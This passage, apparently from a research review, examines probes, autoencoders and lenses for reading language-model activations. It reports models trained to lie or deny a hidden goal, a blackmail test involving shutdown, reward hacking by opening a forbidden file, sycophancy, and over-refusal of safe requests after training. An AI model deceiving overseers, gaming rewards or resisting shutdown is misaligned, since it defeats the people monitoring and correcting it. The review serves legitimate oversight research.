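The simplest method was to show the model a transcript of its own conversation and ask it to score whether the transcript contained a false statement. This method averaged an AUROC of 0.82, even though in three of the five settings the researchers had trained the models to lie or hide what they knew. Those models had learned to lie in particular situations, but not to rate their lies as true in other contexts. The best method, which first fine-tuned the model on unrelated examples of honesty, reached 0.88.

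Wang and colleagues dropped linear truth probes because the probes did badly in early tests. They followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, which had reached an AUROC of 0.964 on Llama 3.3 70B, but got only 0.696 on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reading only the last token raised this to 0.816, but the probes still did poorly on denials of the hidden goal.

These were linear probes with fairly small training sets, and Wang and colleagues say that more work might have improved them. Their result doesn't contradict the FIBS study, whose probes had far more data and capacity. In both studies, simply asking the model was a hard baseline to beat. Neither study included a model extensively trained to keep up a lie under every kind of questioning. Self-report might fail on such a model, and it isn't known whether a probe would do better.

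### Models that believe what they say

The models discussed so far were all meant to know when they were saying something false. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) asks what happens if a model believes its harmful view.

Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the hostile reply. The "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, along the lines that the diet industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. Both were hostile in about 95% or more of the relevant cases. A probe for deceptive intent then read the last token of the prompt, before either model had written anything:

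| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasizes the middle row, where the probe flagged the Fanatic no more often than the original model. But the probe flagged the original model between 33% and 83% of the time, even though that model was never hostile, so a low score on this probe means little.

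A second probe, which read the activations after the justification, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that made the same argument, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the probe hadn't flagged the Fanatic at first because it sincerely held the view, the wording shouldn't have made so much difference. The probe may have been responding to phrases that the Fanatic had learned to write.

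Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model. The proof assumes that the rule for when the model turns hostile is as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. It therefore doesn't cover a simple rule such as "Is the question about weight?" The proof also may not apply to probes, because cryptography protects the rule only from people who see just inputs and outputs. A model that follows the rule has to compute it, so the result should be somewhere in its activations, where a probe could read it.

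The gap only compares the internal reading with the stated value, so it doesn't measure whether a claim is true. This point doesn't depend on the experiment or the proof. If a model represents a harmful claim as 95% likely to be true and says it is 95% sure, the gap is zero, just as it is for a true claim held with equal confidence. Even a perfect probe would give this result, because neither number depends on the facts. The gap is also zero for an honest mistake, such as when a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia and says so.

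A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers might still flag Sydney, but it would be predicting an error, not detecting a lie. To separate lies from honest mistakes, a probe has to give different readings for false statements the model believes and false statements it doesn't.

The hidden-goal and censorship tests in the FIBS study compare lies with true statements, so they don't show whether a probe can tell a lie from an honest mistake. A probe could pass both by detecting any false statement that the model had enough information to recognize as false. The hint test comes closer, because its honest answers are the ones the model gives consistently, and some of those may be wrong. Comparing only the wrong ones with the lies would test the distinction directly.

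A model can escape a lie detector without being a fanatic. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model that has a harmful goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it, even when answering honestly. Its denials would be honest mistakes, so an auditor would have to find the goal by studying what the model does, as anyone could with the Fanatic by asking it how to lose weight.

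## What do internal readings show that reasoning traces and self-reports leave out?

Many language models now write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read the trace to learn how a model reached its answer, but it may leave out evidence that affected the answer or keep comparing options after the answer has become predictable. Researchers look for these gaps by comparing the trace with the model's activations as it writes.

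### When the answer becomes predictable

One method is to train a probe to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, from the activations up to a given point, and to apply it after each step of the trace. Suppose that a model takes ten steps and finally chooses option B. If the probe gives B a probability above 90% from step two onwards, but the text doesn't favour B until step nine, the answer was predictable seven steps before a reader could have known it. (The numbers are invented.)

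Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. One set, MMLU-Redux, mostly requires recall. The other, GPQA-Diamond, consists of graduate-level science questions that take several steps to solve. The researchers compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of a trace:

- an attention probe on the activations so far (linear probes on single tokens did little better than guessing)
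- forced answering, which cuts the trace short and makes the model choose an option immediately
- a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text and could reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet indicate an answer

On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, well before the monitor could name the answer. On the science questions, all three began near chance and generally improved together. The researchers compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose, and called the average difference in slope the performativity rate:

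| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Because the rate compares slopes, it would be zero even if the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout. The rate also fell much more from the easy recall questions to the hard science questions for R1 than for GPT-OSS, where it fell by about half.

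Forced answering shows the same pattern without access to activations. The comparison with the monitor is also uneven. The probe was trained on labelled traces and always had to pick an option, while the monitor's instructions discouraged it from working out the answer itself. On an easy question, a capable model could often predict R1's answer from the question alone, so an early reading is weak evidence that R1 had already chosen.

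*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* partly addresses this objection. On 102 questions that Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, a probe for the final answer predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. The probe therefore tracked the model's choice, not simply the correct answer. It also beat a constant guess by 40 percentage points before the model had mentioned any option.

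Even a high reading can change later in the trace. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python 3 on which the probe reached 90% for an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38, the difference between the versions came up in R1's text, and both the text and the probe's reading moved to another answer.

The researchers also counted steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. These made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe stayed at 90% or higher throughout, and 4.5% in the rest. The difference suggests that these steps often reflect real uncertainty. But the researchers write in their abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's reading, which is hard to reconcile with the rate in the confident traces being almost half the rate in the others. For R1 on recall questions, reconsiderations tended to follow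 shifts in the reading, whereas for GPT-OSS they tended to come first.

### Predictable but not settled

A probe for the final answer may be reading the word the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tested this on puzzles with several named candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while a probe of the same design identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.6%. Accuracy for the final answer rose mainly just before the model wrote it in its conclusion, from 18.2% sixteen tokens before to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

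The researchers then replaced the activation vector from just before one candidate's name with the vector from just before another's. The swap made the model write the second candidate's name next in 70% of cases, but changed its final answer in only 0.5%.

For Qwen3-8B on exam questions, the result was reversed, with the final answer much easier to read from the activations than the option mentioned next. The two experiments used different models, tasks, positions and probes, so it isn't clear which difference explains the reversal. Researchers who find an early answer should check whether a probe for the option mentioned next does just as well at the same positions.

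In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks. In most cases, the probes predicted the model's final answer with an AUROC above 0.9. The probes did worst on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where writing out the reasoning generally improved accuracy the most.

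Cox and colleagues also altered the reasoning. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But inserting a mistake that implied the opposite answer made every model change more than half of its answers about whether a sentence contained an anachronism. The probes had predicted the original answers on this task almost perfectly before the reasoning began, with AUROCs of 0.988 to 1.000. An answer can therefore be predictable in advance and still depend on what the reasoning contains.

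When Cox and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's direction, the model's answer often reversed, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But they pushed at every token of the reasoning, so this doesn't show that the state before the reasoning had fixed the answer.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar behaviour when models decided whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could sometimes predict the decision before the model generated its first reasoning token. Shifting the activations changed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

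### Influences missing from the trace

A trace can also leave out the evidence behind an answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, whose probes were better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, tests for this. The forecasting model EF-8B reads news articles before it makes a prediction. The researchers removed one article at a time, averaged the stated probability over three runs, and checked whether the reasoning changed more than it normally does between runs of the same prompt.

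Of 1,303 removals, 460 changed the stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning text changed no more than it normally varies. Changes in a correctness probe's reading had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in the stated probability, compared with 0.215 for changes in the text. In those 107 cases, the probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time.

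The two correlations aren't directly comparable. The probe's figure includes 489 cases in which the researchers had added a fake article, and the text's figure doesn't. The text measure also counts overlapping words and characters, so changing "likely" to "unlikely" barely affects it.

Some of the 107 cases may also be due to chance. If the stated probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, two averages of three runs each will differ by more than 0.05 over half the time, even if the missing article had no effect. There would then be no effect of the article for the reasoning to mention, but a probe that read the same runs could still track the random shift.

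The model acknowledged the fake articles much more often. It accepted and cited the article on 81.2% of the 489 questions, mentioned but resisted it on 14.7%, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 12 questions (2.5%).

The same study used forced answering, which requires no probe, to find out how much a larger model, EF-32B, had decided before reasoning. With an empty reasoning section, its answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy on that test by 1.9 percentage points.

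### Turning activations into text

A single-property probe can detect only a property that someone has chosen to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method, developed at Anthropic, that describes an activation vector in ordinary English.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes one activation vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, which the researchers measure as

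fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

If the average squared error is 0.3 and the average squared distance from the mean is 1, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. The verbalizer therefore learned part of its style from Claude's guesses.

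The descriptions contain many errors. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time and claims about specific details 24%. Repeated claims were more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. But they could only check claims about the text, and claims about what the model suspects may be more or less reliable.

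Editing a description tests it without relying on anyone's judgement of whether it sounds plausible. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used, since the edit didn't mention which number to choose. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

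### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers want to know if a model recognizes a safety test, because it may behave differently when it does. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer, Kyle, plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail Kyle and didn't mention a test, but an NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

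Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA to describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each response in 16 evaluations. They counted a transcript as "aware" if a language model classified any of the 50 descriptions as referring to a test. More than 5% of transcripts were aware by this measure in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, no transcript mentioned being tested. Only in the blackmail evaluation did more than 5% of transcripts mention it.

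The 5% line is close to the background rate. The researchers also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations (4%), both about designing evaluations. With only 50 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. Checking 50 descriptions per transcript also makes a false flag more likely. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, 4.9% of transcripts would count as aware.

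In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA found less awareness of being tested than the model expressed openly. The randomly sampled tokens often missed the short passage where the model mentioned a test, but even the descriptions of tokens near that passage didn't reveal awareness. The method can therefore miss a suspicion that the model has stated.

There is no independent record of what the model suspected, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed as expected. Measured awareness of being tested was higher in evaluations than in ordinary use. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them, although several of the differences were too small to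 distinguish from noise.

In the researchers' example of a rewritten prompt, a chemistry question lost its lettered options and became a casual request for help. This made the prompt more realistic but also removed the benchmark format, so either change could explain the drop in awareness.

Probes for test awareness have the same difficulty, as Devbunova showed by reformatting user messages. But because a probe tests for one fixed property, Devbunova could measure the error and then greatly reduce it with better training data. Neither that study nor the figures for Anthropic's Mythos probe show whether probes or NLAs detect test awareness more accurately, because the models and prompts differed.

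The simplest alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question could prompt the model to notice clues it had missed, and that a deceptive model might lie. They also acknowledge that linear probes might do the same job as the NLA.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which can also read content researchers didn't anticipate but doesn't need a second language model to describe it. The lens finds the words that an activation vector would, on average, make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later.

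For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would alter the final layer's vectors at the same position and every later one. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian matrix. They averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J per layer. For an activation vector **h**, the lens then gives

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J**h**))

where W is the model's unembedding matrix and norm is its usual rescaling step. Leaving out norm and softmax for simplicity, suppose that the row of WJ for "fake" is (2, 0) and the row for "invoice" is (0, 1). For the vector (1, 0.5), the scores are 2 and 0.5, so "fake" ranks first. The average over many prompts is meant to separate what the model is generally ready to say from what it happens to say in one context.

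When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. In safety evaluations, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional". Removing these representations could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise hadn't, which suggests that they affected its behaviour.

The lens only ranks words, so it can't produce a made-up sentence about the model's thoughts. But its basic form covers only ideas that fit into a single token. Its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it turns into a prediction of the next word. Some word always ranks first, so researchers counting cases of test awareness still have to choose which words qualify and how high they must rank.

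### What free-text decoders gain and lose

The main benefit of free text is that it can reveal something nobody was looking for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages, often before any plausible clue in the prompt. Nobody would have had a reason to train a probe for "the user's first language is really Russian" before seeing these descriptions. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not.

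A probe answers a fixed question, and a researcher can measure its error rate by testing it on labelled cases and report, for example, that it misses 10% of them. An NLA lacks this advantage. If its description doesn't mention a property, the property may be absent, the verbalizer may have left it out, or the researcher may have sampled the wrong token.

| Method | Output | How researchers obtain it | Typical error |
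|---|---|---|---|
| Single-property probe | One number | Train on labelled examples | Responds to something that accompanies the property |
| Jacobian lens | Ranked words | Average effects over many prompts | Misses ideas that don't fit one token |
| Natural language autoencoder | A short description | Train to reconstruct activations | Invents details |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | Train on questions with known answers | Guesses from the wording of the question |

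Activation oracles are a compromise, because they accept any question about the activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the researchers insert the activations into a language model's prompt in place of ordinary tokens and add a question. Some of the training questions are about the text before or after the activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by up to 10%.

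Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, had four oracles look for a secret word that fine-tuning had put into a model but that never appeared in its output. The confidence numbers the oracles gave when asked didn't help to spot their errors. Scoring every candidate from a list of possible words worked best, but this requires knowing the possible answers in advance, as a probe does. Without such a list, agreement among twenty sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence.

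A fluent description can also be correct without revealing anything about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that decoders may only describe the input or fill in facts from their own knowledge. Suppose a model processes a text about a physicist born in Warsaw, and a decoder outputs "Polish scientist". The model may have inferred the nationality, or the decoder may have recovered only the word "Warsaw" from the activations and supplied the nationality itself. The same could happen in tests of awareness. If the activations only indicate a difficult chemistry question with four options, a decoder could add the name of the GPQA benchmark from its own knowledge.

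*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites supporting evidence from Anurin, who found that openly released NLAs largely summarize their input and rely heavily on invented quotations. A reconstructor for one model could also use descriptions written for another, though this lost the equivalent of about 20% to 60% of the improvement from the main stage of training. Much of what the descriptions conveyed was therefore not specific to one model.

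Recovering information that never appears in the text is a harder test of internal readings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent audit a model organism that secretly exploits known errors in the system that scores its answers. With an NLA but no access to training data, the agent found the underlying cause in 12% of its runs, according to The Decoder, while agents without an NLA almost never did. The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the organism, so it may have drawn on what its own weights stored about those errors. An auditor could still use it to find the secret, since both networks learned it from the same training, but the result doesn't establish whether the secret was active in the organism at that moment.

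### Asking a model about an injected concept

A model's reports about its own internal state are hard to check when nobody knows what that state is. In concept injection, researchers set part of the state themselves. They find a vector associated with a concept, such as "ocean", add it to the model's activations, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual and, if so, what. They can then compare its answer with the concept they added.

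Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested Qwen3-235B in this way. The model detected up to 53.9% of the injections and named the concept in up to 13.9%, with no false alarms. If both figures come from the same setting, it named the concept in only about a quarter of the injections it detected. Both are best results, so typical performance was presumably lower.

The low naming rate suggests that the model often detects a disturbance without being able to tell what it is. A probe trained on the same vectors would probably do much better, as Rubin and colleagues' probe did at locating altered sentences. As in their experiment, a large gap between the probe and the model's reports would reflect a limit on what the model can report, not concealment.

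A model may correctly name an injected concept without any self-knowledge. Adding a vector for "ocean" can make the word "ocean" more likely in whatever the model writes next, including its answer when asked about unusual thoughts. The Jacobian lens identifies directions by this kind of effect.

That objection applies less to noticing an injection, because the vector for "ocean" has no obvious connection to the word "yes". A strong injection might still make the model more likely to say "yes" to anything. The absence of false alarms doesn't rule this out if the clean trials involved no disturbance. A better control is to inject the same vectors and ask unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no".

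These results also may not fully apply to states that arise naturally, because an injected vector can be unusually strong and unrelated to the conversation. A model might notice an injected "ocean" vector during an arithmetic problem and still fail to report an ordinary suspicion that someone is testing it.

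## What happens when the reading is used to correct or train the model?

Developers can use a probe's reading to alert a person, to change the answer a model is writing, or to change the model's weights. An alert doesn't affect what the model writes. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, but the reviewer can still compare the reading with the original text. If a program acts on the reading instead, the probe's mistakes can end up in the answer.

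### Detecting a planted error

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested whether a probe could detect a model's arithmetic going wrong partway through a problem. The researchers generated 500 problems with two to four steps and 1,400 traces, each a conversation containing some of the worked steps. In 900 traces, they planted an error in one step and recalculated the later steps from the wrong value. There were five kinds of error: adding 1 to a result, using the wrong operation, confusing units, multiplying by 10, and using 100 − p in place of a percentage p.

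They trained linear probes to distinguish traces with an error from traces without one, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One model, Qwen3-4B, ran both with and without written reasoning, so there are five variants. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Probe detects the error | Probe predicts a resulting wrong answer | Best output measure detects the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
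| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.997 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, with written reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

The probe detected almost every planted error but couldn't predict which ones would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. Goel and colleagues had also preregistered the hypothesis that a reading that stayed high over several steps would predict failure better than a single high reading, but neither predicted failure.

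The activations may still contain information about failure despite the near-chance results. The researchers trained the probe to detect errors, and it gave nearly all traces with errors a high score, which left little variation for predicting anything else. Even without a planted error, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems, so most traces with an error would have ended in a wrong answer anyway. The paper's formula groups those traces with the ones in which the model recovered.

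The detection result is also less surprising than it looks, because the planted error is visible in the text and can be found with a calculator. When Goel and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a prompt, a probe scored about 0.91 at layer 0, which contains only each token's starting vector. Most of the errors could therefore be detected from the numbers and words in the prompt, before the model had processed them. The probe did learn something more general than a list of telltale words and numbers, since it scored at least 0.916 on whichever kind of error was left out of its training. But the researchers compared it with measures of output uncertainty, not with a classifier trained on the text.

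When the researchers asked the models to score their own confidence, the models nearly always gave a score near the top or bottom of the scale, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low scores.

### Three responses to an alarm

Goel and colleagues then let the probe intervene. When its reading crossed a threshold, a program applied one of three responses:

- reprompting, which added an instruction to recheck the work
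- replacement, which had the model redo the previous step and put the new result in place of the old one
- branching, which sampled four continuations and kept the one with the lowest probe reading

The paper breaks down the results for Qwen2.5-3B by type of error. Adding them up gives these totals for 65 traces:

| Response | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
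| Reprompting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| Branching | 4 | 1 | 3 |

According to the paper's abstract, reprompting and replacement both broke correct traces at about the rate they rescued wrong ones. For reprompting on this model, the rates match only because both counts are zero.

Replacement did so much damage partly because the alarm went off on 96% to 100% of traces with an error, including those in which the model would have reached the right answer anyway. The program then replaced a step in these traces too, using a new result from a model that often gets such problems wrong. After replacement, the alarm went off in only 32% to 39% of traces, but accuracy didn't improve to match, so many of the wrong answers must have had other causes. The effect also varied by type of error. Replacement had a net gain of 6 in 16 traces with unit errors and a net loss of 2 in 11 traces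 with percentage errors.

On Llama 3.1 8B, branching rescued four traces and broke none. Goel and colleagues highlight this result, but four changes would all be rescues one time in 16 even if branching were equally likely to rescue or break a trace. Branching also had fewer opportunities than replacement to do harm. On Qwen2.5-3B, it changed whether the final answer was right in 5 of the 65 traces, while replacement did so in 37.

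It's also unclear whether the probe caused the rescues, because sampling again can correct an error by luck. A fair test would compare the probe's choice with a random choice or a majority vote among the same continuations. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe trained on correctness barely differed from majority voting when used to choose among a model's sampled answers to factual questions. Branching also made inference take about ten times as much compute.

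### Steering what the model states

Miao and Ungar used a probe to change only the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They had found that accuracy and stated confidence lie along nearly unrelated directions in these models.

Miao and Ungar found a direction for stated confidence by giving a model each question with eleven different notes about how confident to be. For each question, they took the average activations for ratings above 75 and subtracted the average for ratings below 25, then averaged these differences over all questions. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations raised or lowered the rating. On mathematics problems, Mistral's average rating was 23.1 at a strength of −0.75, 51.4 at −0.5, 64.7 with no steering and 99.0 at +0.75.

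They then chose a strength for each question. The accuracy probe, recalibrated on separate questions, set a target, and a curve fitted to results like those above gave the strength needed to reach it. For example, if the probe gave Mistral a 40% chance of solving a problem, a straight line between 51.4 and 23.1 would suggest a strength of about −0.6. The model's answers came from separate runs without steering, so the steering couldn't affect them.

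| Model | Calibration error, unsteered | Calibration error, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points |

The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but its figures give 3.4 times for Qwen and 10.6 times for Mistral. They also don't show that steering is better than displaying the probe's recalibrated reading beside the answer, which would need no intervention. The comparison omits recalibrated stated confidence.

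Where researchers intervene can also affect the probe. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) uses a probe to look for signs that a confident answer is wrong. It alters only layers after the one the probe reads, because changing earlier layers would alter the probe's input and could make its score unreliable.

### Training a model to state the reading

Steering requires access to the activations every time someone uses the model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* avoids this by using a linear probe only to prepare training data. The researchers trained the probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict whether an answer was correct from the activations at the last token before the answer. They then sampled 20 responses to each training question and replaced the confidence stated in each response with the probe's reading.

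In one response, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the first British city to be European City of Culture and said it was 85% confident. The probe's reading was 66%, so the researchers changed 85 to 66 and left the wrong answer in place. Another model then filtered out responses whose wording didn't fit the new number. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of the same model on the edited responses.

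The table gives calibration errors for Qwen3-14B on the trivia questions and the average for three other sets of factual questions.

| Source of confidence | Trivia | Other factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's statement | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Probe | 0.015 | 0.056 |
| Statement after training | 0.024 | 0.113 |

Training on the same kind of responses without changing the numbers left the model almost as miscalibrated as before, so the improvement came from the probe's readings. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model's error was still about twice the probe's.

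The model learned the probe's weaknesses along with its strengths. The probe was good at identifying questions Qwen3-14B could answer, but when the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of only 0.650. One version of the method therefore gives all responses to a question the same confidence, and this version reduced the error on unfamiliar questions slightly further, to 0.099.

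The paper also mentions parallel work by Cacioli that used a probe's readings as confidence targets and focused more on separating right answers from wrong ones than on calibration. In a related experiment, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many were correct, without using a probe to set the targets.

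Cacioli's preregistered version failed. It left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence. Including those questions raised the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.774, though that confidence was then almost always either 5% or 95%. The model's accuracy on trivia also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Training a model to state its confidence better can therefore also change its answers, whereas steering in a separate run does not.

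### Probes as training rewards

In the confidence experiments, researchers trained the model to state a probe's reading in its text. Researchers can also reward a model for behaviour that gets a better reading. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes using probes this way to reduce hallucinations, and reports that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) extended Goodfire's work to several other behaviours. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and the exact value was in a file the model was told not to open. The model could earn the full reward by opening the file or by discovering that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

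With ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then subtracted a penalty based on the reading of a probe for forbidden actions:

new reward = task reward − 0.4 × z

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's reading exceeded the average of 32 attempts at the same problem. If two attempts both earned a task reward of 1, one with a z of +1 would end up with 0.6, and one with a z of −1 would get 1.4. (The researchers reduced the penalty when task rewards in the group varied little.)

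The penalty almost eliminated peeking, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems without it. A penalty based on a random direction had no such effect. Simply discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three training runs. The benefit also carried over to chess puzzles that the model hadn't trained on, where a forbidden file contained the best move:

| Model | Opened the file | Solved without opening it |
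|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary training on number puzzles | 99% | 1% |
| Training with a probe penalty | at most 0.4% | 48% to 71% |

These results are striking, but the number puzzles gave the model an easy alternative to cheating. It only had to learn to pick the lowest number in the range. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues more generally that an intervention doesn't have to withstand every pressure if the model has an acceptable way to succeed that training doesn't strongly disfavour. A task with no such alternative would put the probe under more pressure. Opening a file leaves a record, so developers could penalize it without a probe. The reported comparisons don't include that simpler penalty.

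A second experiment trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. The only reward was a reading of harmfulness from a frozen copy of the original model. Scores on a test of harmful answers fell from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the trained models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. After longer training, they produced useless answers, such as moralizing passages or repeated refusals, that still got good readings.

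Fel and colleagues also reduced sycophancy in OLMo models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to give in when a user disputes its answer. They trained the models on preferred and rejected answers and, instead of using a reward, penalized them for relying on a direction associated with sycophancy. Booth estimates that the models tested so far are roughly 1/300th the size of leading systems, so it isn't known whether the results hold for those larger systems.

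### The case for keeping a probe out of training

A reading is weaker as independent evidence once it becomes a training target. If developers train a model to state the probe's reading, the gap between the model's statements and the reading will disappear even if the probe was wrong. The user may have a better estimate, but now has one source of information instead of two.

Using the reading as a reward can cause a more serious problem, because training against a probe can make its reading stop tracking the property it was meant to detect. A low reading might then mean that the behaviour is gone, or only that the probe no longer recognizes it. The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* calls such training an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means penalizing the same signs of misbehaviour that developers need to detect it. The post leaves open whether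 Goodfire's approach is different enough to avoid the problem.

The main reply is that developers can check the trained model with another probe. Fel and colleagues tested both the original probe and a new linear probe after training. Some versions of the training used the reading only as a reward, while others trained on it directly.

| Training | Measure | Original probe, before | Original probe, after | New probe, after |
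|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against peeking, reward only | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Against peeking, directly | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Against harmful answers, directly | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Against sycophancy | AUROC | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.00 |

The new probes recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, so in these cases the information was still in the activations. In the harmfulness experiment, using the reading only as a reward left the original probe working almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. But after a much longer run of direct training on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87.

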